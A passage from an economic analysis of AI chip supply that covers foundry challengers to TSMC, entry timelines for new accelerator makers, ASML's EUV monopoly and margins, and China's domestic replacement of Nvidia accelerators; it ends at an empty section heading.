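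If demand keeps growing, the new fabs will gradually relieve the shortage from 2027. In the worst of Matsuoka's scenarios, demand peaks in 2027 and the new supply arrives as demand falls, causing a crash in 2028. That would resemble the DRAM gluts of 1985 and 2008.

### TSMC's challengers

Samsung has made chips for other companies since 2005. In 2019 it announced plans to spend 133 trillion won (about $115 billion) by 2030 to become the leader in chips other than memory. It made Nvidia's 2020 generation of gaming chips, and in 2022 it began 3-nanometre production a few months before TSMC, but it reportedly lost customers because of low yields. Its largest publicly known recent order, a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla signed in July 2025, averages about $2 billion a year. Samsung also makes HBM, so it could in principle supply an entrant with both the processor and the memory.

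Intel made chips for other companies from about 2010 to 2018 with little success and tried again in 2021. Its foundry division, which also makes Intel's own processors, lost about $20 billion in 2023 and 2024 combined, and nearly all of its revenue in those years came from Intel itself. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would use Intel's newest process for a chip.

Rapidus was founded in Japan in 2022 with no existing manufacturing business. It licensed a 2-nanometre process from IBM, began building a fab on the island of Hokkaido in 2023, produced its first working transistors in 2025 and aimed for mass production in 2027. By 2025 the Japanese government had approved about ¥1.7 trillion (roughly $11 billion) of support. James reports that TSMC could invest $64 billion in 2026. At that rate, the support would equal about two months of TSMC's spending.

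The challengers' delays, unlike TSMC's, seem to come from weak demand. Intel moved the opening of its Ohio fab from 2025 to the end of 2026, and Samsung moved its Texas fab to 2025, according to TrendForce. Both dates slipped again. In February 2025 Intel postponed Ohio to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to match its spending to demand. TSMC moved Fab 2 forward because customers pressed it to. A challenger's yields improve with practice, but it gets little practice until customers place orders, and customers are reluctant to order before yields improve.

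Even a successful challenger in chip manufacturing would do little to lower accelerator prices. If the processor dies in a B200 cost Nvidia nothing instead of about $900, and the chip still sold for $32,000, Nvidia's margin would rise only from 80% to 83%. Competition in manufacturing would first benefit the chip designers, and buyers would gain only if the designers also competed with each other.

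### Schedule one: design a chip and buy manufacturing

OpenAI considered building its own foundries but prioritized chip design because of the cost and time foundries would require, according to Fortune (2024). The next table compares OpenAI's schedule with one that allows 21 months for design, the middle of the usual range. Both schedules allow the same time for the other steps.

| Step | Fast design (months from start) | Ordinary design (months from start) |
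|---|---|---|
| Hire a team and decide what to build | 0–7 | 0–7 |
| Design the chip, up to tape-out | 7–16 | 7–28 |
| Make and package the first samples | 16–22 | 28–34 |
| Test, correct and install the first systems | 22–30 | 34–42 |
| Raise output to large volume | 30–42 | 42–54 |

These steps have to happen in order, and together they take three and a half to four and a half years. Other work can overlap with them. Programmers can write software before the chip exists, as Amazon's did for Trainium2 by mounting two older chips on the new board. The entrant can also build its data centre during this time, though late power equipment or cooling would leave finished chips idle.

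An entrant can also sign memory and packaging contracts before it has a working chip, but this is risky. Memory makers usually agree on HBM prices about a year ahead, so an entrant on the fast schedule has to commit at about month 18 to have memory for its first systems in month 30. It doesn't receive its first silicon until month 22. If the chip then fails, the entrant owes money for memory it can't use, unless it can resell the memory.

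Matsuoka's timetable for an entrant is much shorter. It begins in mid-2026 and requires chips in racks about 15 months later, before the last quarter of 2027. That matches Google's pace in 2013–15, but the entrant's chip would be far more complex and would need scarce memory. Even on that timetable, he gives the entrant a 25% chance of success and a 41% chance of a loss. These figures are his own judgements, not model results. Without a secure memory supply, he puts the chance of a loss above 60%.

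An entrant that started in January 2027 would reach large volume between mid-2030 and mid-2031. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028, and most of the new memory fabs open before 2029. The entrant would therefore probably face lower prices than those that attracted it.

### Schedule two: build the foundry first

An entrant needs a new foundry only if the existing ones won't sell it enough capacity. Accelerators use relatively few wafers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates that one large fab with ten EUV machines could make about 24 million chips a year the size of Nvidia's 2020 accelerator, the A100. Epoch AI estimates that all the accelerators delivered in 2025 amounted to more than 10 million H100 equivalents, so one such fab might have supplied the whole industry.

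If an experienced foundry decides to build a fab in the United States for the entrant's chip, permits, construction and equipment take 38 months. The entrant designs its chip during that time, and even an ordinary design is ready by month 28, ten months before the fab can make its first wafers. After month 38, samples take six months, testing and correction take eight, and increasing production to large volume takes 12, so the entrant reaches large volume in month 64.

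A foundry that also has to develop its process needs more time. Rapidus planned to take about five years from its founding to mass production, using a licensed process. Customers could test chips on early wafers during that time, install their first systems in year five and reach volume in year six. A delay as long as Intel's would add three years.

| Route | Years to first use | Years to large volume |
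|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes the chip, fast design | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| TSMC makes the chip, ordinary design | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Experienced foundry builds an American fab first | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| New foundry develops its process, on Rapidus's original plan | 5 | 6 |
| New foundry with a three-year delay | 8 | 9 |

### What money can speed up

A company can shorten the wait for new capacity by putting up the building early and ordering the equipment once demand appears. In Fab 2's case, that would still leave a wait of 15 to 20 months. VerWey puts a fab's building at 20% to 40% of its total cost. TSMC's earlier plan for three Arizona fabs cost $65 billion, or about $22 billion each, so an empty building costs roughly $4–9 billion.

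Faster design shortens the schedule less than its publicity suggests. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has reported that AI made one stage of design up to 50 times faster, but Wang warns that gains on selected tasks don't measure the time to deliver a chip. If AI halved design time, the fast schedule would shrink from 42 months to about 38 and the ordinary one from 54 to about 44. An entrant waiting for a new fab would gain nothing, because its design would be finished before the fab anyway.

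Customers can pay a foundry to move their wafers to the front of the queue, but each wafer still has to go through hundreds of steps in sequence. Extra engineers help find a fault sooner, but they still have to wait for corrected chips. Yields improve mostly with practice, which a new foundry can get only by running wafers that customers may not want.

Waiting for equipment can delay new capacity even for the richest buyers. In late 2022, lead times for some chipmaking tools reached 24 to 30 months, and paying more mostly changed who received a machine first. Foundries can buy some tools from several suppliers, but they have to wait for ASML to supply EUV lithography machines.

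## Lithography: a case study of slow entry

ASML (2026) expected to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans 30% more for 2027. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports that the company expects its planned output to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. Chipmakers that can't wait have no alternative, because ASML has been the only supplier of EUV machines since EUV chips reached volume production in 2019. Its gross margin has risen since then.

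### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern with light. The light picks up the pattern from a plate called the mask, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest line one exposure can print is about k × λ / NA wide, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a process factor that engineers struggle to push below 0.3.

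Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35 and lets them print lines of about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and print lines of about 12 nanometres. ASML's newest "High-NA" machines have an NA of 0.55 and print lines of about 7 nanometres.

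Light of that wavelength is hard to make. A generator drops 50,000 beads of molten tin a second through a vacuum. A laser pulse flattens each bead, and a stronger pulse turns it into plasma at more than 200,000 °C, which gives off EUV light. Around 2011 the source produced roughly 10 watts. ASML needed about 250 watts for a machine that chipmakers would want to run all day, and did not demonstrate that until 2017.

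Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to use mirrors. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, and reflects about 70% of the light that hits it. After eleven reflections, 2% of the light is left (0.7 to the eleventh power). If a rival's mirrors reflected 65%, only 0.9% would be left, less than half as much, and the number of wafers the machine can print in an hour would fall by roughly the same proportion.

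The German firm Carl Zeiss makes those mirrors only for ASML. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build, and without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and a second supplier would make no economic sense for many EUV parts. An entrant therefore has to copy much of this network as well as the machine.

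### Leaders before EUV

The market leader in lithography changed three times before EUV, so barriers to entry weren't always this high. Perkin-Elmer, an American instrument maker, led the market in the 1970s with a projection machine launched in 1973. Another American firm, GCA, began selling the first commercial stepper in 1978. A stepper exposes the wafer one small area at a time, which allows finer detail.

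Nikon introduced its own stepper in 1980 and Canon followed. The Japanese machines were more reliable, and Nikon made its own lenses while GCA had trouble with the ones it bought. Nikon overtook GCA in the mid-1980s, when a slump in chip sales was sharply reducing GCA's orders. Perkin-Elmer sold its lithography business in 1990, and GCA's new owner closed GCA in 1993.

Philips and ASM International, two Dutch companies, founded ASML in 1984. ASML bought the parts that were hardest to make from specialists such as Zeiss, while Nikon and Canon made most of theirs. In 2001 ASML launched a machine that measures one wafer while exposing another, so the expensive optics spend less time idle. It overtook Nikon in about 2002, 18 years after its founding, and widened its lead with immersion machines, which it first shipped in 2004.

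### Who paid for EUV

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, printed the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium that put about $250 million into EUV research at US national laboratories. ASML joined in 1999, but Nikon and Canon stayed outside because of American worries about Japanese competition. ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006. Volume production began in 2019, about 33 years after Kinoshita's images.

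ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on its own EUV research over 17 years. It also paid about €2 billion for Cymer, the American maker of its light source, and €1 billion for a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business. In 2012 three of its customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, pledged €1.38 billion towards ASML's research and bought 23% of its shares.

Nikon and Canon built experimental EUV machines in the 2000s and then gave up. ASML had by then taken most of the immersion sales that could have paid for the work. Japan's chipmakers, their natural first customers, were shrinking. The light sources were also so weak that nobody knew whether EUV would be profitable. Nikon instead kept improving its immersion machines and relied on customers exposing each layer several times. Even ASML wanted its customers to share the risk of EUV, so Nikon's choice was reasonable at the time.

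### ASML's margin

The 2014 row in the table comes from Finboard's *ASML HOLDING NV (ASML) Income statement*. The other annual figures come from ASML's *Summary US GAAP Consolidated Statements of Operations* for 2020, its 2021 equivalent, and *Financial performance* for 2024 and 2025.

| Period | Revenue (€ billion) | Gross margin | Research (€ billion) | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
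| 2014 | 5.9 | 44.3% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 2019 | 11.8 | 44.7% | 2.0 | 17% |
| 2020 | 14.0 | 48.6% | 2.2 | 16% |
| 2021 | 18.6 | 52.7% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 2024 | 28.3 | 51.3% | 4.3 | 15% |
| 2025 | 32.7 | 52.8% | 4.7 | 14% |
| Quarter to March 2026 | 8.8 | 53.0% | 1.2 | 14% |
| Quarter to June 2026 | 9.3 | 54.0% | 1.3 | 14% |
| Quarter to September 2026 | 11.7 | 57.5% | about 1.2 (forecast) | about 10% |

ASML's margin stayed between 44% and 46% from 2014 to 2019, rose by eight points in the two years after EUV reached volume production, and then ranged between 50% and 53% until 2025. The latest quarter's margin is the highest in the table but still 17 points below Nvidia's 74.8%. At those margins, ASML's prices are 2.4 times its direct costs and Nvidia's are four times.

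ASML's margin is lower than that of a firm with competitors, which is puzzling for a monopolist. Part of the explanation is cost. In 2025 ASML recognised sales of 48 EUV machines, and Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts EUV system sales at €11.6 billion, an average of €242 million each. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines, which cost about €350 million each according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. That leaves about €230 million for a standard machine, more than heise's range of €170–200 million. Each machine contains a great deal of other companies' work, and ASML has to build it, install it and get it running at the customer's plant.

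New machines are especially costly to make. ASML warns that reaching profitable margins on a new technology can take years, and High-NA sales lowered its overall margin in 2025. High-NA machines earn a lower margin than ASML's average even though they have no direct competitor.

Zeiss's profits explain little of the gap between ASML's margins and Nvidia's. ASML's share of the profits of companies it partly owns, chiefly Zeiss's optics unit, was €217 million in 2025. If that is a quarter of the unit's profit, the whole is about €870 million, or 2.7% of ASML's sales. Even with all of that profit, ASML's margins would be far below Nvidia's. Research spending doesn't affect gross margin, but it widens the gap in operating margin, which was 34.6% for ASML in 2025 and 67% for Nvidia in its latest quarter.

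ASML also has powerful customers. Its largest accounted for 23.9% of sales in 2025, and its two largest for 38%. But a handful of cloud companies buy more than half of what Nvidia sells, so concentrated buyers can't be the whole explanation. ASML's relationship with its customers may matter more than how few they are. A lithography machine runs for decades, and service and upgrades brought in a quarter of ASML's revenue in 2025. The same few customers helped pay for EUV and decide how soon to adopt the next machine. TSMC complained publicly about the price of High-NA in 2024 and planned its next processes without it.

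ASML may choose not to charge as much as it could. In its report, it describes selling at a "value-based price", one tied to what the machine is worth to the customer. Raising its margin from 57.5% to 75% would require a 70% price increase if costs stayed the same. If EUV machines account for a tenth of the roughly $900 that Nvidia pays TSMC for the processor dies in a B200, that increase would add about $63 to the cost of a chip that sells for at least $30,000. Akimitsu concludes that the danger in such a chokepoint is losing the supply rather than paying more for it.

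So buyers at the end of the chain could afford a far more expensive machine, which means something else holds the price down. ASML's accounts would look the same whether the price was low because of the company's own restraint or because its customers bargained it down. The present shortage may help to distinguish restraint from slow contracts. ASML's new orders rose from €18.9 billion in 2024 to €28.0 billion in 2025, but many of those machines reach customers a year or more later, so any price increase would take time to appear. If the margin is still below 60% on machines that ASML delivers in 2028, after years of excess demand, slow contracts will no longer be a good explanation.

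### Repeated exposures on older machines

A chipmaker without EUV can split a dense pattern across several masks and print them one after another, slightly offset. Immersion machines print 28-nanometre-class chips in a single exposure and can reach the 7-nanometre class by using several masks, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018.

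The cost of using repeated immersion exposures instead of EUV sets a rough ceiling on what ASML can charge for an EUV machine. Assume an immersion machine costs €75 million and exposes 300 wafers an hour, against 230 for a current EUV machine. If one EUV exposure replaces four immersion exposures, matching one EUV machine takes about three immersion machines, or €230 million. If it replaces three, the figure is about €170 million. Each additional exposure also needs extra etching and coating, so avoiding EUV costs more than these figures. ASML's actual price of about €230 million is therefore close to the value of the machine on layers where the older method still works, and below it on finer layers where that method fails.

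The extra exposures also lower yield. Suppose a chip has 20 critical layers, each needing three extra exposures, and each extra exposure ruins 0.5% of the chips. The 60 extra exposures would leave 74% of the chips usable. A chipmaker that can buy EUV machines won't accept that loss for long, but one that can't might.

Until 2026 this substitute did little to weaken ASML, because ASML sells it. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* puts the company's share of the immersion market at 98.7%, so customers that decided against EUV mostly bought other ASML machines. An independent maker of immersion machines would change that.

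### China's machines

In July 2026 The Information reported that a Chinese state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion lithography machines, with first deliveries due that year to the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Its sources wouldn't name the manufacturer. ASML's shares fell more than 7% on the next trading day. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to produce such machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s.

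The forecast may still be right about scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts planned Chinese output at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the deliveries as limited commercial deployment. Nobody has published how many good wafers a machine prints in a month, which a chipmaker also needs to know.

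Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, showed new machines for wafers and for advanced packaging in November. SMEE claims that domestic suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its wafer machines, and that the machines are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The percentage is weak evidence of performance, because the remaining components could include the lens.

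These machines compete directly with ASML's. Customers in China bought 29% of ASML's output in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, nearly as much as ASML earned from EUV systems worldwide. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, so Chinese suppliers could take much of this business without developing EUV machines of their own.

The EUV project is further behind. In early 2025, scientists in Shenzhen finished a prototype that fills most of a factory floor, according to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on a Reuters investigation. Former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the design, and the builders used second-hand parts from old ASML machines. The prototype makes EUV light but had produced no working chips, and James still described it as a machine without chips in August 2026.

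The Chinese government wants its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to produce chips by 2028. People close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, and the main obstacle is optics of the kind Zeiss makes. In October 2026 China announced progress on EUV, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still found a wide gap with ASML.

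An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China's project at a stage ASML reached about 15 years before volume production. At ASML's pace, China would reach volume production around 2040. It should be quicker, because it knows which approach works and can hire people who have done it. But salvaged parts can supply one prototype, not a production line, so China still has to develop its own equivalents of ASML's suppliers.

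One problem that held back Intel's and Samsung's foundries was a lack of customers to practise on, and China has a way to solve it for its lithography suppliers. Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, finances these suppliers and connects them with chipmakers such as SMIC, according to *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026). A Chinese chipmaker that can't import the best machines has a strong reason to put up with a bad one while the supplier improves it.

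### Canon, Substrate and xLight

Canon's alternative to EUV is nanoimprint, which presses a patterned stamp into a soft layer on the wafer, without EUV light or mirrors. Canon bought the American developer of the technique in 2014, put a machine on sale in October 2023 and delivered one to a Texas research institute in 2024. Canon says the machine prints 14-nanometre lines, close to what standard EUV machines manage, at a much lower price. But the stamp touches the wafer, so a speck of dust can damage both, and stamps wear out. Memory makers can tolerate more defects than processor makers because they build in spare cells, so nanoimprint is more likely to take some memory layers from ASML than to replace EUV in accelerators.

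Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. It raised $100 million in 2025, about 1% of what ASML spent on EUV research and acquisitions. Substrate plans to use its machines in its own chip factories, with production from 2028, rather than sell them. It would therefore compete directly with TSMC, and ASML would lose sales only if Substrate's factories took orders from TSMC and other ASML customers. Substrate has shown sample patterns, which are a long way from working chips at good yields.

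xLight, a Californian start-up whose executive chairman is Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, supplies a part. It is developing a particle accelerator that would replace the tin light source and feed up to 20 EUV machines at once. The US Commerce Department agreed in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million. xLight would compete with ASML's Cymer unit, but its customers would still need ASML's machines, and brighter light would make those machines more productive. If it succeeded, some of ASML's profit might move to xLight, which would be relocation rather than erosion.

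### A small market or a high barrier

One explanation for the long absence of entry is that the EUV market was too small to repay the cost. Suppose an entrant spends €1 billion a year on development for ten years, then sells machines for ten years while still spending €1 billion a year on research. If its investors want a 10% return, it needs a profit after research costs of about €2.6 billion a year in the second decade. If it expects to share the market equally with ASML, the Cournot model gives each firm a gross profit of a quarter of total sales. The table uses a price of €230 million per machine, except in the 2025 row, which uses actual sales.

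| Market | EUV machines | EUV sales (€ billion) | Entrant's yearly profit after research (€ billion) | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | 11.6 | 1.9 | Can't break even |
| 2026 | 65 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 95% |
| 2027, as planned | about 85 | 19.6 | 3.9 | 67% |
| 2028, if ASML adds another 30% | about 110 | 25.3 | 5.3 | 49% |

By these figures, staying out made sense until very recently, whatever ASML's margin, and entry could soon make sense for a confident firm. The calculation understates the difficulty of entry, because ASML's research budget more than quadrupled between 2014 and 2025 as its sales grew. If half of the 2025 budget goes to EUV and an entrant has to match that €2.3 billion a year, the investment wouldn't pay off even in the 2028 market. Sutton's argument about escalating research fits lithography better than accelerators, since ASML spends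 a larger share of its revenue on research than Nvidia does.

The other explanation is that money can't buy what an entrant lacks, so the barrier would hold at any margin. China is the best test, because the size of the market hardly matters there. Washington began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, so Chinese chipmakers can't buy one at any price. After more than six years of state funding and work by thousands of engineers, China has a prototype that has not produced any chips.

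Based on the mirror arithmetic, a copy would probably struggle commercially even once it works. A machine whose mirrors reflect 65% of the light would print about 44% as many wafers as ASML's, so it would be worth about €100 million to a buyer who could choose either. If ASML's average system margin applies to EUV, its machine costs about €107 million to build, and a copy with the same costs would sell at a loss. Even if ASML earned a 75% margin, the copy would make little money unless ASML reached that margin by raising its price. Chinese buyers can't choose ASML's machine, so a poor machine can be worth building in China but not elsewhere.

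Neither the small market nor the high barrier fully explains why entry has been slow. Nikon and Canon had much of the skill but left EUV before a market existed, which fits the small market. China has the money and the demand but is still years away, which fits the high barrier. Private investors have backed new ways of printing and a better light source, and ASML's latest annual report names Nikon and Canon as its main rivals only in DUV. The market is now heading towards €20 billion a year, so a new EUV programme at either company would be the clearest sign that market size was the obstacle.

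China's record also gives a rough estimate of the delay. If the prototype produces chips between 2028 and 2030, that will be nine to eleven years after the programme began, even with the design already known. After ASML's first pre-production machines in 2010, it took another nine years for its customers to reach volume production.

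## China: a market closed to the leader

Chinese lithography suppliers can sell imperfect machines because their customers can't buy ASML's best ones. Chinese accelerator designers have had a similar advantage over Nvidia since 2022, when Washington began to limit which chips Nvidia could sell in China. Beijing later discouraged companies from buying even the permitted chips. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang telling the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. With much of that supply gone, China is a rough natural experiment in how fast rivals can replace a dominant supplier and whether they then earn high margins.

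### How the market closed

Washington began cutting Huawei off from the most powerful foreign chips and chipmaking machines in 2019, and the table lists the main steps since then. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* covers most of the period from 2023 to early 2026, and the last entry comes from China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026).

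| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of Nvidia's best accelerators | |
| October 2023 | Also bars the slowed-down versions that Nvidia had made for China | |
| December 2024 | Restricts sales of HBM | |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Tells companies to stop ordering Nvidia chips |
| December 2025 | Allows the H200 | |
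| Early 2026 | | Permits H200 orders, for specific institutions and uses |
| October 2026 | | Still requires approval to import Nvidia chips that US rules allow |

The H200 is an H100 with more memory. The H20 satisfied the 2023 rules with a peak computing speed about 15% of the H100's.

Since mid-2025 Beijing has been at least as large an obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China as Washington. Early in 2026 the Chinese government's list of approved AI hardware included only two companies, Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon, according to *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026). Huang visited Beijing during the May 2026 summit between the American and Chinese presidents, but sales did not recover.

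### Who filled the gap

The market research firm IDC estimates how many accelerators each supplier ships to China. The 2025 figures below come from Tom's Hardware, and those for the first half of 2026 come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Where IDC's 2026 figure is only a percentage, the table shows that percentage of 2 million, the total implied by Nvidia's and Huawei's numbers.

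| Supplier | Units, 2025 | Share | Units, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 256,000 | 6% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (owned by Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | not given | | about 60,000 | 3% |
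| All suppliers | about 4 million | | about 2 million | |

Chinese suppliers together held 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that their share had passed half. In the three and a half years after the first controls, domestic firms went from a few per cent of the market to a majority.

A newcomer needs about that long to design a chip and reach large volume at TSMC, but Cambricon had started in 2016 and Huawei had announced its first Ascend accelerators in 2018. China's record therefore shows how fast existing rivals can expand, and a market without such rivals would take longer to fill.

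Chinese firms have replaced Nvidia's chips in China without adding much to total shipments. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators there in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more, so other designers must have made up the rest. Total shipments were about the same as in an average half of 2025, while Nvidia's worldwide revenue roughly doubled.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with IDC's count. Nvidia reported that China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or less than $0.9 billion. At $25,000 each, that would buy at most about 36,000 chips, far fewer than the 678,000 IDC counted over six months. Phoenix New Media's *Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market falls to 34%* (2026) points out that IDC doesn't specify which Nvidia products it counts, or whether they include the B200 and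 the newer B300. The remaining chips could be cheaper models, distributors' existing stock, or chips that came through other countries. Several recent smuggling cases fit the last explanation. Nvidia has probably lost a larger share of its revenue in China than of its users there.

Estimates from the brokerage Bernstein differ even more. It put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025, level with Huawei's, and forecast 8% for 2026. Even if Nvidia had shipped nothing after June, its 2026 share by IDC's count would be 8% only if the whole market reached 8.5 million units, more than twice its 2025 size. The two firms must be measuring different things, so combining their figures to show a fall from 55% to 8% would be meaningless.

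### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Analysts told the Associated Press that Huawei's best accelerators, the Ascend 950 series, are roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. But Tom's Hardware reports a claim that Huawei's Atlas 350 card has nearly three times the performance of an H20. If that refers to peak arithmetic, the card has less than half the performance of an H200. Tom's Hardware itself puts Chinese data-centre chips five to ten years behind, which seems too pessimistic if any of them come near the H200, a 2024 product. The gap with Blackwell is much wider, and Peddie puts it at multiple generations.

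These differences make unit shares a poor guide to who supplies China's computing power. If each Huawei chip did 45% as much work as an H100, the 572,000 that Huawei shipped would equal about 260,000 H100s. Nvidia's 678,000 would equal only about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, but 1.7 million if they were all B200s. Huawei could therefore have supplied anywhere from less than a sixth as much computing power as Nvidia to two and a half times as much. Li reports that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, which suggests that the H20 case overstates Huawei's share of computing power.

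### Do the new suppliers earn high margins?

Huawei is unlisted and publishes neither prices nor margins for its accelerators. Cambricon is listed in Shanghai, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) contains enough detail to estimate both. The company sold 117,436 chips and cards, very close to IDC's estimate, and nearly all its revenue came from data-centre products. Average revenue works out at about 55,000 yuan ($7,700) per unit, against a direct cost of about 25,000 yuan ($3,400).

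| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Gross margin | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.17 | 56.7% | −0.45 |
| 2025 | 6.50 | 55.2% | 2.06 |
| Quarter to September 2026 | 3.53 | 56.5% | 1.40 |

*Cambricon's first annual profit*, by Yan, gives the company's 2024 loss, and CFi.CN's *Cambricon's gross margin rises and its inventory passes 10 billion yuan* (2026) gives its latest margin. That margin is about 18 points below Nvidia's but higher than the 50% that AMD earned across its whole business in 2025. Cambricon's *Third-Quarter Report 2026* puts its profit for the first nine months of 2026 at 27.7% of shareholders' equity, or about 37% a year. If investors would accept a 10% return, most of that is economic rent.

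Cambricon's margin has stayed within two points of 56%, even though the company tripled its unit sales in 2025 and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more in early 2026 than a year before. In the Cournot model with unit-elastic demand, a firm with 5% of the market should earn a margin of 5%. A small supplier can earn eleven times that if customers can't get enough chips from anyone, or if the approved list keeps out the alternatives. Both are true in China, where demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in June 2026, according to an analyst quoted by ABC News. As in the rest of the world, new suppliers have taken market share without lowering margins.

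Other Chinese designers earn less. Hygon kept about 19% of its revenue as net profit in the first nine months of 2026, according to China Securities Journal's *Leading Chinese AI chipmaker's profit rises 147%, inventory tops 10 billion yuan* (2026), but it also sells ordinary processors. MetaX, a start-up that former AMD engineers founded in 2020, forecast a nine-month profit of 587–717 million yuan, but that profit must have come from a one-off gain. Zheng (2026), in *Cambricon's revenue and net profit both double in the first three quarters*, calculates that MetaX may have made a loss in the third quarter, and it lost 99 million yuan in the first. The second quarter must therefore have brought in about 710 million yuan of profit on about 760 million of revenue.

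### What limits output

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has to make its most advanced chips without EUV machines. Peddie reports that only about 20% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre-class lines work. At that yield, a wafer that holds 60 large accelerators would produce 12 working ones. Cambricon aimed to ship 500,000 accelerators in 2026, which would take about 42,000 wafers at that yield and about 21,000 if the yield doubled.

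The low yield probably shows up in Cambricon's costs. Half of those costs, about $1,700 per unit, are "direct materials". These are probably mostly wafers, since Cambricon lists packaging and other materials separately. Nvidia pays TSMC about $900 for the processor dies of a B200, a far more powerful chip.

Better yields don't require new factories, so this limit could ease in less than the three to five years that a new foundry takes. SMIC also has captive customers whose orders it can use to improve its process, unlike Intel's and Samsung's foundries. But as long as ASML can't sell it EUV machines, every additional layer that needs repeated exposures will lower its yield.

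HBM is the other constraint. Since the December 2024 rule, Chinese designers can't openly buy it from the three large makers, so a Chinese company has to make it as well. The most likely is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM. Its revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, seven times the figure a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). Its chief executive credits new capacity, better yields and high DRAM prices. These profits will pay for research, but they also give CXMT a reason to keep making ordinary DRAM. Money alone isn't enough, since even Samsung needed 19 months to get one generation of HBM through Nvidia's tests.

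Cambricon's accounts suggest that some of its inputs arrive before others. At the end of September it held 11.7 billion yuan of inventory, equal to almost two years of its cost of sales. Nvidia held about four months' worth in July. A firm short of every input would hold little inventory. Cambricon may be stockpiling wafers while it waits for memory, or the reverse. It may also be preparing for a new chip or guarding against further controls, or it could be struggling to sell some of its products. If it had to write off half of this inventory, the loss would exceed its profit for the first nine months of the year.

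Cambricon's shipments are well behind its target of 500,000 accelerators for 2026. IDC's estimate of its market share implies that it shipped about 100,000 in the first half, and its revenue grew only 13.5% from the second quarter to the third, so it will probably ship fewer than half the target. It also aims for at least 100 billion yuan in revenue over 2026–28. If it reaches the 15.5 billion that analysts expect for 2026, revenue would have to grow by almost 90% in each of the next two years to meet that goal.

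Huawei's growth may be slowing too. Its shipments in the first half of 2026 were up to 90% higher than a year earlier. But it shipped more than 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, which leaves at most 510,000 for the second half of that year, so shipments could have risen by as little as 12% from that half to the next. When a leader has to leave a market, an entrant can take share very quickly until it runs out of factory output.

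### Entry with guaranteed customers

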